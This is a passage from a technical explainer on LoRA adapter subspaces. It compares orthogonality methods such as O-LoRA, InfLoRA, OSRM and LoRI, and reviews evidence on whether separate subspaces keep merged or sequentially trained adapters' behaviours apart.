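BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where U contains k output directions and V contains k input directions, both common to all the adapters. Only the small k by k matrix Σᵢ belongs to adapter i.

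For up to 100 adapters, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues recommend setting k, the number of shared directions on each side, to about seven more than half the number of adapters. A hundred adapters then need 57 directions, compared with 1,600 if they were all orthogonal. Each further adapter needs about half a new direction instead of 16. For larger collections, they sort the adapters into clusters and give each cluster its own shared directions.

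The counts of 16 directions for 500 adapters and 57 for 100 come from different methods, which may explain why they seem inconsistent. Kaushik and colleagues subtract an average and count the directions that explain most of the variation in the factors. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues approximate the complete updates and choose the number of directions that preserves performance. A few directions may explain most of the variation while less prominent ones still matter for particular tasks.

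*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) predicts a similar pattern from theory. If several tasks share one adapter, its rank must grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct task directions or clusters. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026), which builds new adapters from common directions, limits the hypothesis to similar tasks and types of data.

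Unrelated adapters would be hard to compress this way. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues prove that if N updates have equal size and are mutually orthogonal, the approximation loses at least 1 − k²/N of their total squared size. With 1,000 adapters and 16 shared directions, the loss would be at least 74%. The errors for real adapters were also large, but clearly smaller than for random ones, so the real adapters had something in common.

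Many of these errors were harmless. Adapters with a reconstruction error below 0.6 reliably kept at least 99% of their original performance, and some improved. Much of an adapter's update therefore seems unnecessary for its task, and a measure of overlap between complete updates may mostly reflect parts that hardly affect behaviour.

### Overlap caused by the starting values

Adapters can also share directions because they started from the same random values. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for Llama-2-7B on classification and summarization, using either the same or different random starting values. The input factors were highly similar when adapters shared starting values, even if their tasks differed, but had little similarity when the starting values differed, even if the task was the same. The input factors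 hardly changed direction during training, so their similarity mostly reflected their starting values.

The output factors start at zero, so they have no random starting direction to keep. When the starting values differed, the output factors were more similar to each other than the input factors were, and they stayed about equally similar across tasks. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) had already found signs that initialization matters. When it reversed the usual procedure on RoBERTa, setting A to zero and B to random numbers, the difference between the factors also reversed.

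A shared initialization complicates the evidence for shared subspaces. If 500 rank-16 adapters all started from the same input factor A and training barely changed it, their input factors would lie close to the same 16 directions even if the tasks were unrelated. A common direction in the output factors is better evidence of shared structure, although it may reflect the base model more than the tasks. A direct test would be to retrain all the adapters, each from a different random A, and count the input directions they share.

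An operator can reduce overlap between the adapters' input subspaces, but not their output subspaces, by giving each adapter its own random initialization. This takes no extra work and keeps the input overlap close to the random level, at least when training changes the input subspaces as little as it did in Ban and Ji's experiments.

### Activations favour a few directions

A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the d/r limit counts all directions equally. To reduce crosstalk, Zhang and Zhou initialize adapters along the directions with the least variation. This can limit what the adapters learn, because each one receives only the component of the activations that lies in its input subspace. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) proves that an adapter's capacity to learn depends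 on the size of that component.

Suppose, for example, that 96 of 4,096 directions contain 90% of the activations' squared length, and the other 4,000 share the remaining 10%. Six rank-16 adapters fit into the 96 strong directions, and each reads 15% of the squared length. Another 250 fit into the weak directions, and each reads 0.04%. All 256 adapters are orthogonal, as the limit allows, but an adapter in the weak directions would need an output factor about 19 times as large to have the same effect as one in the strong directions.

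Adapters therefore compete for the strong directions. Training can increase the overlap, because each update to an adapter's input factor A is a combination of the activations in its training data. If two tasks produce similar activations, their adapters' input factors move towards similar directions. How far they move depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so some adapters may move more than the small amount that Ban and Ji observed.

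Avoiding the strong directions altogether can also lower an adapter's accuracy on its own task. Zhang and Zhou found that the drop could be significant when A was frozen in the low-variance directions, so they used those directions only as a starting point and let training change A, which it did by up to about 14%. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition* proposes a compromise that splits each adapter into two parts. One part reads along strong directions common to all tasks, and the other along directions that the current task uses heavily but earlier tasks hardly use.

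### Shared directions save storage but reduce separation

A shared subspace reduces storage because each adapter needs only a few coefficients of its own. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues used this approach to serve over 1,000 adapters at 1.6 times the throughput of a standard system and 80% of the speed of serving a single adapter.

The same sharing leaves little room for orthogonal adapters. If all the updates lie within k common directions, the limit becomes k/r instead of d/r. For rank-16 adapters, 16 shared directions fit only one and 57 fit three. When several adapters from such a collection are active together, they read from and write to largely the same directions. They may still work well together if they push the output the same way, but the operator can't rely on orthogonality to prevent interference.

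### The limit does not count behaviours

The d/r limit is the number of subspaces that can be orthogonal to one another in one weight matrix, but it does not guarantee that this many behaviours will remain separate. Adapters can be orthogonal on both sides and still produce crosstalk, as the earlier rank-1 example showed. In *LILAC*, merging orthogonal adapters preserved people's faces no better than merging ordinary ones, although the output factors were orthogonal to within a tiny error.

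The number of dimensions is unlikely to be the first obstacle for a set of value adapters. Nineteen rank-16 adapters, one for each of Schwartz's values, would need only 304 of 4,096 dimensions. But even if the utilitarian adapter U and the deontological adapter D wrote in orthogonal directions, the model would still have to give one answer about whether the lie is permissible, and the separate subspaces would not determine which adapter prevails.

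The number of distinct behaviours can exceed the number of separate subspaces, because two adapters can use the same input and output directions but connect them differently. With 16 shared directions on each side, the matrix Σᵢ has 256 entries that can vary from one adapter to another. In the simplest case, one rank-1 adapter adds a direction to the output and another subtracts it, so they have opposite effects despite complete subspace overlap.

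Adapters can also occupy different layers. If each adapter changed only one of 32 layers, the limit of 256 per layer would allow 8,192 rank-16 adapters without any two sharing a subspace in the same matrix. Their effects could still interact, because each layer passes its output to the next. Changing a single layer may also not be enough for an adapter to learn its task.

Swapped adapters avoid the limit because only one is active at a time. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues tested adapters that they had compressed together using a shared basis. Using one adapter did not improve performance on another adapter's task, which suggests that sharing a basis had not transferred skills between them. Thousands of such adapters can remain distinct in a space with room for only a few hundred orthogonal ones.

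## How are adapters trained to stay in separate subspaces?

Some training methods restrict a new adapter's output directions, while others restrict the input directions it responds to. The methods also differ in what a developer must know about the other adapters. O-LoRA requires the finished earlier adapters, InfLoRA and OSRM require information about the other tasks' data, and LoRI requires neither.

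### Why continual learning met the problem first

In continual learning, data from earlier tasks is usually unavailable when a new task arrives. Training the same weights on each new task overwrites values that earlier tasks depend on. Adapters seem to offer an easy solution, because a developer can train a new adapter for each task and freeze the old ones.

The problem returns at test time if nobody tells the model which task an input belongs to. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, point out that many methods then add all the adapters at full strength. For an activation h from an old task, the newest adapter adds BₜAₜh to the output, which is the crosstalk term described earlier. The model can therefore forget an old task even though the old adapter's weights have not changed.

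Continual learning makes it easier in one respect to keep adapters in separate subspaces. The adapters arrive in a known order, so a developer can train each new one in a subspace separate from those of the existing adapters.

### O-LoRA step by step

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced O-LoRA, which later methods often use as a baseline. It builds on orthogonal gradient descent (2020), which keeps each new training step orthogonal to the gradients of earlier tasks. The gradient of a task's loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so a small step at right angles to it leaves the loss almost unchanged. Storing those gradients is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so O-LoRA uses the earlier adapters as a compact record of the important directions, on the hypothesis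 that each adapter's subspace captures its task's gradients.

For task t, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the base weights and adapters 1 to t − 1, but leave those adapters active.
2. Add a new adapter with factors Aₜ and Bₜ.
3. Train the new adapter on task t, with a penalty for overlap with each earlier adapter.
4. Freeze it too, and keep all t adapters active for testing and for the next task.

With the output factor written as B, the loss is

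−Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²

The first part is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer y to each input x. The second part is a penalty, weighted by λ, that sums the squared entries of BᵢᵀBₜ. Each entry is the inner product of one old output direction and one new one. At rank 8, each earlier adapter adds 8 × 8 = 64 squared inner products, so the penalty for the fifteenth adapter sums 14 × 64 = 896 of them for each adapted matrix.

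The penalty discourages overlap but does not prevent it. Halving Bₜ and doubling Aₜ leaves the update unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a low penalty does not mean that two subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in their experiments with four tasks. In one of their 15-task experiments, they used 0.5 for the first 11 tasks and 5 for the last four. An operator with a different sequence of tasks might have to search for suitable values.

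The developer can add finished adapters to the base weights to save memory during use, but has to keep a copy of each Bᵢ to compute later penalties. Each adapter also depends on the earlier ones, because it is trained while they are active. If the utilitarian adapter U from the earlier example were trained first and the deontological adapter D second, D would learn to correct a model that already contained U, so removing U afterwards could change D's answers.

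### Input factor or output factor?

Published descriptions of O-LoRA differ on which factor it penalises. *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, which tracked the overlap left by O-LoRA over 24 months of facts, places the penalty on the input factors. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, write the penalty as ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², which applies to the output factors.

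The original formula agrees with Cao and Wu. Wang and colleagues write the update as AB instead of BA, and penalise AᵢᵀAₜ. Their A has one column for each output direction, so it is the factor that Hu and colleagues call B. A programmer who penalises "A" in software that uses Hu and colleagues' letters can easily constrain the input factor by mistake. Results published under the name O-LoRA may therefore come from two different methods.

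As the earlier rank-1 example showed, only orthogonal output factors stop a new adapter from directly cancelling an old one's contribution within a layer, and the crosstalk remains whether the penalty makes the input or the output factors orthogonal.

The output version probably also removes more overlap, because input factors with different random starting values already have little similarity, as Ban and Ji found. However, its d/r limit on the number of orthogonal subspaces is lower than the input version's wherever a matrix has a narrower output than input.

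### What the penalty achieved

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, a language model with about 0.7 billion parameters. The shorter test used four text-classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story, and the longer one used 15 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Each score below is the accuracy after training on the last task, averaged over all the tasks and over three task orders.

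| Training method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| A separate full model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| One model trained on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

The second and third rows differ only in the penalty, which added 9.4 points with four tasks and 8.4 with 15. On the 15-task sequence, freezing the earlier adapters had already prevented most of the forgetting.

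O-LoRA scored 8.5 points below separate models with 15 tasks but 5.8 points above them with four. The gain with four tasks suggests that those tasks helped one another. The scores therefore reflect both interference and useful transfer, and the table does not separate the two. O-LoRA's score also depended on task order, ranging from 64.8 to 72.3 across the three 15-task sequences.

O-LoRA's advantage over other methods was smaller than the paper suggests. LFPT5, which trains a prompt and generates practice examples from earlier tasks, scored 72.7 with four tasks and 69.2 with 15. Wang and colleagues say O-LoRA led by over 24% with four tasks, but the averages in their table differ by only 3.1 points.

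O-LoRA also reduced the damage to general knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B model on four classification tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, fell from 37.5% to 28.6% without the penalty and to 33.6% with it.

These tests did not fill the available space. Even at rank 16, the highest rank Wang and colleagues compared, 15 adapters would need only 240 of the 1,024 dimensions in T5-large's layers. They acknowledge that they did not test hundreds of tasks.

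Later methods score higher on the same benchmarks. For N-LoRA, Cao and Wu report 78.8 with four tasks and 72.4 with 15. N-LoRA penalises the sum of the absolute values of the new update's entries, which pushes many of them to zero, and does not compare the new adapter with earlier ones. Two updates with few nonzero entries rarely change the same weight, and if they never do, their inner product is exactly zero. But the penalty also makes the update smaller, which reduces crosstalk in any direction. N-LoRA's success therefore raises the possibility that part of O-LoRA's benefit comes from restraining the new adapter. Independent tests of O-LoRA examine this more directly.

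Liang and Li identify another weakness: the new adapter still acts at full strength on old tasks. Their method adds a gate meant to reduce the adapter's effect on inputs from those tasks.

### Keeping away from earlier tasks' inputs

*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) restricts each new adapter to a subspace of its input, designed so that learning the new task does not interfere with the old ones.

The supplement to *InfLoRA* explains why the input side matters. If a layer computes e = Wh, the gradient of an old task's loss L with respect to the weights is

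∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂e) hᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of hᵀ, so the gradients for a task lie in the space spanned by its activations. Adding a new adapter BₜAₜ changes the old loss, to a first approximation, by

(∂L/∂e)ᵀ Bₜ(Aₜh)

If the rows of Aₜ are orthogonal to the old activations, Aₜh is zero for each old activation h, and the layer's output for h does not change at all. This protection is stronger than the first-order formula implies.

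Gradient projection memory, an earlier technique on which InfLoRA draws, makes this practical without keeping old examples. It stores a matrix M whose columns are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the old activations. To remove those directions from a proposed input factor, one computes

A ← A − AMMᵀ

If A then stays fixed while B trains, every change to the weights remains within the chosen input subspace.

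The earlier rank-1 example shows how the projection can weaken an adapter's response to its own task. An old task has the activation h₁ = (1, 0.5, 0), and a new adapter starts with A₂ = [0, 1, 0], so its response to h₁ is 0.5. The projection changes A₂ to [−0.4, 0.8, 0], which gives A₂h₁ = −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. If the new task has the activation (0, 1, 1), the adapter's response to it falls from 1 to 0.8. If the new task resembles the old one, with activation (1, 1, 0), the response falls from 1 to 0.4.

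Liang and Li call this a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (learning new ones). If the old activations span the whole space, protecting all of it leaves no input directions for the new adapter to use. A usable method can then protect only the directions in which the old activations are strongest.

The method also protects only the old tasks. The new adapter avoids their activations, but the old adapters may still respond to the new task, which their developers could not have anticipated. The new adapter can learn to compensate if the old ones are active while it trains. In a computer-vision conference paper, Liang and Li report that InfLoRA outperformed existing methods on several datasets.

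### Starting where other tasks' activations are weakest

OSRM, the method that Zhang and Zhou developed, prepares adapters for merging instead of learning in sequence. Before training adapter 2, it looks for an input factor that responds as little as possible to a sample of activations from task 1. With the k sampled activations as the rows of H₁, the problem is

minimise ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖², subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

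The condition makes the rows of A₂ orthogonal and gives them length 1. Without it, the best solution would be A₂ = 0, and the adapter would have no effect.

The solution follows in four steps:

1. Let S = H₁ᵀH₁/(k − 1), which measures how strong the activations are in each direction. The quantity to minimise then equals (k − 1) tr(A₂SA₂ᵀ).
2. Write S = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of S, a set of orthogonal directions, and the diagonal entries of Λ are their eigenvalues λⱼ, which give the strength of the activations along each one.
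3. Let M = A₂V. Its rows are also orthogonal and have length 1, and the trace becomes Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is the squared length of column j of M. Each cⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to r.
4. The sum is smallest when cⱼ is 1 for the r smallest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest. The rows of A₂ should therefore be the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

Suppose a four-dimensional space has eigenvalues 9, 4, 0.9 and 0.1. The best rank-2 input factor uses the two directions with the smallest eigenvalues and picks up 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 of the total strength of 14. A random rank-2 factor would pick up 7 on average.

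The minimum is zero only if at least r eigenvalues are zero. The activations typically have full rank, so every eigenvalue is positive once there are enough samples, and some response to the other task always remains.

Freezing A₂ at this solution lowers accuracy on the adapter's own task because it can slow the training of the output factor, B₂. The gradient for B₂ is (∂L/∂e)(A₂h₂)ᵀ, and A₂h₂ is small if task 2's activations are weak in the same directions as task 1's. OSRM therefore uses the solution only as a starting point.

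Training A₂ reduces the protection. Even a small movement towards a strong direction can matter, though Zhang and Zhou regard the resulting change of up to 14% as marginal. In the example above, a row along the weakest direction picks up a strength of 0.1. Moving it by 14% of its length towards the strongest direction raises this to about 0.27, which is still much less than the 3.5 a random row picks up on average.

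With more than two tasks, Zhang and Zhou average the sampled activations for each task and train each adapter not to respond to the other tasks' averages. For eight tasks, an adapter in a layer with hundreds of dimensions can have exactly zero response to all seven of the other averages. It may still respond to individual activations, because they differ from their averages. Averaging uses less memory and reveals less about private data, but it protects less against interference than the two-task formula suggests.

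Zhang and Zhou tested OSRM on the eight language-understanding tasks mentioned earlier. They merged rank-8 adapters by task arithmetic, scaling each update by 0.3. On RoBERTa-large, OSRM raised the merged score from 70.04 to 76.59 and slightly lowered the separate adapters' average, from 88.05 to 87.87.

| Model | Separate adapters | Merged | Merged with OSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.05 | 70.04 | 76.59 |
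| T5-large | 86.38 | 52.96 | 55.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.42 | 65.68 | 68.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.54 | 73.22 | 74.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.94 | 63.28 | 72.75 |

On RoBERTa-large, OSRM recovered about 36% of the loss. The benefit ranged from 1.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B to 9.5 on Llama-3-8B, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied between tasks. On RoBERTa-large, the score for judging grammar rose from 18.57 to 32.25, still less than half the unmerged adapter's score, while the score on one paraphrase test did not change. OSRM helped most when Zhang and Zhou merged more than five adapters.

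More information about the other tasks did not always help. Zhang and Zhou tried between 2 and 5,000 samples per task and got the best results with 10 or 100, depending on the merging rule. With 5,000 samples, two of the three rules tested performed worse than they did without OSRM. Zhang and Zhou suggest that avoiding the other tasks too thoroughly discards knowledge that the tasks share.

OSRM also has to be applied before training. Zhang and Zhou tried to apply it to finished adapters by rewriting each update to use the input directions it recommends. The separate adapters' average fell from 88.05 to 35.07, and merging them gave about 35 with every merging rule they tested. The conversion had already destroyed most of the adapters' skills, so merging caused almost no further loss.

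### Random input factors and sparse output factors

LoRI, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves each input factor at its random starting values and trains only the output factor. The dense version trains every entry of B. The sparse version trains a tenth of them, which it selects as follows:

1. Train B on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Rank the entries of all the B matrices in the model by absolute value, and mark the largest 10%.
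3. Reset B to zero and train again, changing only the marked entries.

On Llama-3-8B at rank 32, this cuts trained parameters from 84 million for ordinary adapters to 44 million for the dense version and 4.4 million for the sparse one. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety, then merged all four by adding their scaled updates. They measured safety by how often the model refused harmful requests, and programming by how many problems it solved in at least one of ten attempts. All scores are percentages.

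| Adapters | Language understanding | Mathematics | Programming | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary, merged | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| Dense LoRI, separate | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| Dense LoRI, merged | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |
| Sparse LoRI, separate | 86.8 | 62.7 | 59.6 | 93.8 |
| Sparse LoRI, merged | 81.2 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 84.7 |

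Dense LoRI almost eliminated the large loss in programming. It lost slightly more than ordinary adapters in language understanding and mathematics, and slightly less in refusals. If random input factors prevented interference in general, the benefit should have appeared on all four tasks. The programming result may also depend on the base model, because ordinary adapters for Mistral-7B lost only 1.2 points in programming after merging. Sparse LoRI lost more than the dense version on every task. Zhang and colleagues gave its updates a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.4, so dilution may explain part of the extra loss.

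The safety adapter is the closest of the four to a value adapter. When it was merged with the others under dense LoRI, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 7.2% to 13.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.3% to 16.2% on Mistral-7B. Ordinary adapters did worse on Mistral-7B, where the share rose from 8.1% to 24.4%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging may not be enough where safety is critical, and propose training in two stages. The developer first trains a safety adapter, then trains a separate copy of it on each task. In the sparse version, the second stage changes only the entries marked for the new task, so most of the safety training remains in place. This version preserved refusals better than the dense one, and even outperformed the separate dense safety adapter. Ordinary adapters lost much of their safety training, especially after training on about 170,000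 language-understanding examples.

The two stages produce one adapter with both behaviours, rather than a safety adapter and a task adapter in separate subspaces. An operator can use this adapter alone and avoid merging. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to sparsity and note that the masks for different tasks overlap by only about 1%. If that 1% is a share of all entries, it is the overlap expected by chance, since two random selections of 10% of the entries would have about 1% in common.

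### Multiplying the weights instead of adding to them

Cao and Wu's method, OLieRA, replaces the sum W₀ + BA with

W₀ ⊙ exp(BA) ≈ W₀ + W₀ ⊙ (BA)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and exp applies to each entry separately. An entry of 0.1 in BA raises the corresponding weight by about 10%, whatever the weight's size. Cao and Wu argue that such proportional changes better preserve the structure that pretraining gave the weights. Their name for the method refers to Lie groups, the branch of mathematics from which they take the formula.

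The change makes crosstalk harder to control because the input subspace of A no longer determines which activations the adapter ignores. An ordinary adapter adds nothing when Ah = 0. Suppose one row of the base weights is [1, 2], the matching row of BA is [1, −1] and h = (1, 1). The ordinary adapter adds 1 − 1 = 0, but the multiplied version adds approximately [1, −2]h = −1.

OLieRA also penalises the product of each pair of updates. In its approximate form, the penalty for adapters i and j is

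‖(J + BᵢAᵢ)(J + BⱼAⱼ)ᵀ‖

where J is a matrix of ones. Cao and Wu describe this as orthogonality between complete updates, but it is not orthogonality in the usual sense. Every entry of exp(BA) is positive, so the exact product can never be zero. When the approximate product is multiplied out, only the term BᵢAᵢAⱼᵀBⱼᵀ involves both adapters, and it disappears if their input factors are orthogonal. Despite its origins in O-LoRA's output-side penalty, OLieRA's penalty is thus closer to a constraint on the input side.

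OLieRA still scored slightly higher than N-LoRA on T5-large, with 79.6 on four tasks and 72.6 on 15. On LLaMA-7B with four tasks, OLieRA scored 77.7, N-LoRA 77.6 and O-LoRA 76.1. When Cao and Wu kept the penalty but replaced multiplication with ordinary addition, the four-task score on T5-large fell to about 77.2. O-LoRA scored 75.8 on the same test, so most of OLieRA's lead over it came from the multiplication.

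That lead may partly reflect longer training. Cao and Wu trained on each T5 dataset twice, while Wang and colleagues trained on each once, and the two papers report identical O-LoRA scores. Cao and Wu describe the improvement on long sequences as modest.

They also measured how much the last update changed weights that mattered to the task before it. The measure is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, each multiplied by that weight's estimated importance. Across the three task orders, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 for O-LoRA and from 1.04 to 3.92 for OLieRA, and was almost zero for N-LoRA. OLieRA had the highest accuracy even though it changed important weights the most. A method can therefore retain earlier tasks while changing the weights they rely on, and some of the changes may have helped both the earlier and later tasks.

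### What each developer has to know

All these methods require the same base model, but they differ in what else a developer needs before training a new adapter.

| Method | What it constrains | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | New output directions, against earlier ones | The output factors of all earlier adapters |
| OLieRA | The new update, against earlier ones | Both factors of all earlier adapters |
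| InfLoRA | New input directions, against earlier tasks' activations | A stored basis for those activations |
| OSRM | The starting input directions, against all other tasks' activations | Sample activations from every other task |
| LoRI | Input directions, by fixing them at random | Nothing about other adapters or tasks |

O-LoRA and OLieRA suit a single organisation that trains adapters in sequence and keeps them all. An outside developer could also use O-LoRA to keep a new adapter separate from those that others have published. But two developers working at the same time can't avoid each other's adapters, because neither adapter exists yet.

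OSRM lets developers train their adapters at the same time if they first exchange activations. Zhang and Zhou used 100 samples per task, and developers could share averages instead of individual records. Developers must also know all the tasks in advance. A ninth adapter added to a finished set of eight can be trained to avoid the other eight tasks, but the existing adapters were not trained to avoid the ninth.

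LoRI is the only one of the five that independent parties could use without any exchange, though N-LoRA's sparsity penalty has the same advantage. The parties must still use different random numbers, because running the same software with the same default seed could give them identical input factors. They could achieve exact orthogonality by agreeing on a public list of orthogonal directions and giving each party a separate block, up to the d/r limit. That would require a registry to assign the blocks but no exchange of data or adapters.

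Value adapters need a different kind of coordination because their developers may want them to respond to the same inputs. If U's developer sent D's developer activations from questions about lying, training D with InfLoRA or OSRM would make it less responsive to those questions, which it is meant to answer. An output-side penalty such as O-LoRA's would allow D to respond to them while reducing the overlap between its output directions and U's, but D's developer would need a copy of U.

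## Does keeping the subspaces separate keep the behaviours separate?

Keeping the subspaces separate does not reliably keep the behaviours separate. Orthogonality penalties have raised average scores on several benchmarks, but this does not show that less overlap caused the improvement. To test that, an experiment has to change only the overlap. Two experiments come close, one on language models and one on image generation, and neither found a clear benefit.

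### Learning twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts one at a time to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. A typical fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use a fact as well as repeat it. One asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would not, because the cold would melt it.)

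In the orthogonality test, each of twenty facts had its own rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices, and earlier adapters stayed frozen and active. One version added an O-LoRA penalty on overlap between the new adapter's input factor and those of earlier adapters. The control was identical but without the penalty. Both scores below are averages over three matched runs. Accuracy is for questions about the first 19 facts, asked after the model had learned the twentieth.

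| | Control | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of input subspaces | 0.00760 | 0.00288 |
| Correct answers | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The penalty removed 62% of the overlap, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues do not consider this an established improvement. Merging each adapter into the base weights before training the next, without the penalty, gave 45.6% accuracy.

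There was little overlap to remove. The layers of Qwen3-4B are 2,560 wide, so random rank-16 input subspaces would overlap by 0.00625 on average, and the control's overlap was only slightly higher. Pushing these nearly orthogonal adapters further apart did not clearly help, but the experiment did not test adapters that overlap heavily. It also concerns only the input factors, so it does not show what separating the output factors would do.

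The training data for later facts mattered much more. In another experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others, with each adapter merged into the weights. When the model learned each later fact from one sentence repeated in two formats, it answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly. When it learned them from varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. The repeated sentences also changed the weights more, so larger updates may explain part of this gap. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

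The model retained traces of the forgotten facts. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that the model had learned from repeated-sentence training but now got wrong on every question. Learning such a fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact learned later. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an earlier adapter's contribution can survive in the weights while a later one determines the answer. Orthogonal subspaces could help preserve the earlier contribution, but they would not make it determine the answer.

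*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* also found no significant benefit from O-LoRA in an image classification test. Forgetting was 13.5% with ordinary adapters and 12.9% with the O-LoRA penalty. But the penalty hardly changed the average angle between the subspaces, which was about 60 degrees in both cases, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of orthogonality. The paper concludes that orthogonal methods help only when adapters would otherwise overlap substantially. The fact-learning result is consistent with that view, although neither experiment tested adapters with high overlap.

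### Exactly orthogonal outputs in an image model

The most direct test comes from image generation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, a different group from the one behind LoRI, made the adapters' outputs exactly orthogonal for every activation. This is a stricter condition than a training penalty can enforce. Their method, orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout, works as follows for two adapters:

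1. Compute each adapter's output, BAh, separately.
2. At random, assign each position in the output to one adapter or the other, with equal probability.
3. Set each adapter's output to zero wherever the position belongs to the other adapter.
4. Double the remaining numbers, so that each adapter keeps its average strength, and add the two outputs.

Suppose two adapters' outputs are (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 4), whose inner product is 11. If the first adapter keeps only positions one and three, the second keeps only two and four, and the remaining values are doubled, the outputs become (4, 0, 6, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 8). Their inner product is zero because the two adapters never contribute to the same position.

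Deleting half of each output could change the images even if orthogonality had no effect, so the experiment included ordinary Monte Carlo dropout as a control. This dropout also deletes each number with a probability of one half and doubles the rest, but it chooses the positions separately for each adapter. About a quarter of the positions are kept in both outputs, so the outputs are generally not orthogonal.

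Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained a rank-128 adapter for each of 30 concepts on the image generator SDXL. They combined the adapters in all 435 pairs and generated four images per pair with each method, using the same starting noise across methods. Five participants saw reference pictures of both concepts and chose which of two generated images represented them better. A majority vote decided each of the 1,740 cases in a comparison.

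| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain sum against orthogonal dropout | Plain sum preferred in 81.3% |
| Plain sum against ordinary dropout | Plain sum preferred in 84.0% |
| Orthogonal against ordinary dropout | Orthogonal preferred in 52.7% |

Both kinds of dropout made the images look worse. On MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, the plain sum scored 62.8, orthogonal dropout 59.7 and ordinary dropout 59.6. The participants were not told to ignore quality, so the 81.3% does not show that orthogonality makes concepts mix more.

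The comparison between the two kinds of dropout is fairer because their image quality was almost equal. Orthogonal dropout won by so little that Zhang, Ding and colleagues consider the two methods indistinguishable, and its lead might come from its slightly better image quality. If interference between outputs were the main reason concepts fail to combine, removing all of it should have made a larger difference. However, participants made one overall judgement, and the study did not separately measure whether features of one concept appeared on the other.

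Zhang, Ding and colleagues also suggest that interference may sometimes improve images, because the plain sum looked best. Their control makes this unlikely. Ordinary dropout leaves the expected inner product of the two outputs unchanged, yet it lowered image quality as much as orthogonal dropout did. The numbers that dropout deletes are therefore a better explanation for the loss of quality than the removal of interference.

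Another of their findings may explain why orthogonality helped so little. A single adapter still produced a recognisable version of its concept when dropout deleted 90% of its output, so half the positions can carry almost the whole concept. Two adapters could therefore each pass a nearly complete concept to the next layer in separate positions, and that layer would still have to combine them into one image.

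### What the weights do not reveal

Orthogonal outputs can also interact when they pass through a nonlinear function. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives the leading term of this interaction. Suppose two adapters change the input z₀ of one unit by a and b, and the unit applies a function σ. Their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

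σ″(z₀) · a · b

where σ″ measures how sharply the function curves at z₀. Orthogonality only requires the products a · b to add up to zero across all units, and the individual products can still be large.

For example, suppose two units each square their input, and both inputs start at zero. One adapter changes the inputs by (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Each adapter alone produces the output (1, 1), so their separate effects add up to (2, 2). Together they change the inputs to (2, 0), and the output is (4, 0) instead of (2, 2).

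Interference also depends on the prompt, which comparisons of weights leave out. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) summed pairs of rank-16 adapters for language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much each adapter alone changed the model's scores for possible next tokens, then added these changes to predict the effect of the summed adapters. They expressed the difference between the predicted and actual effects as a share of the total change from the base model.

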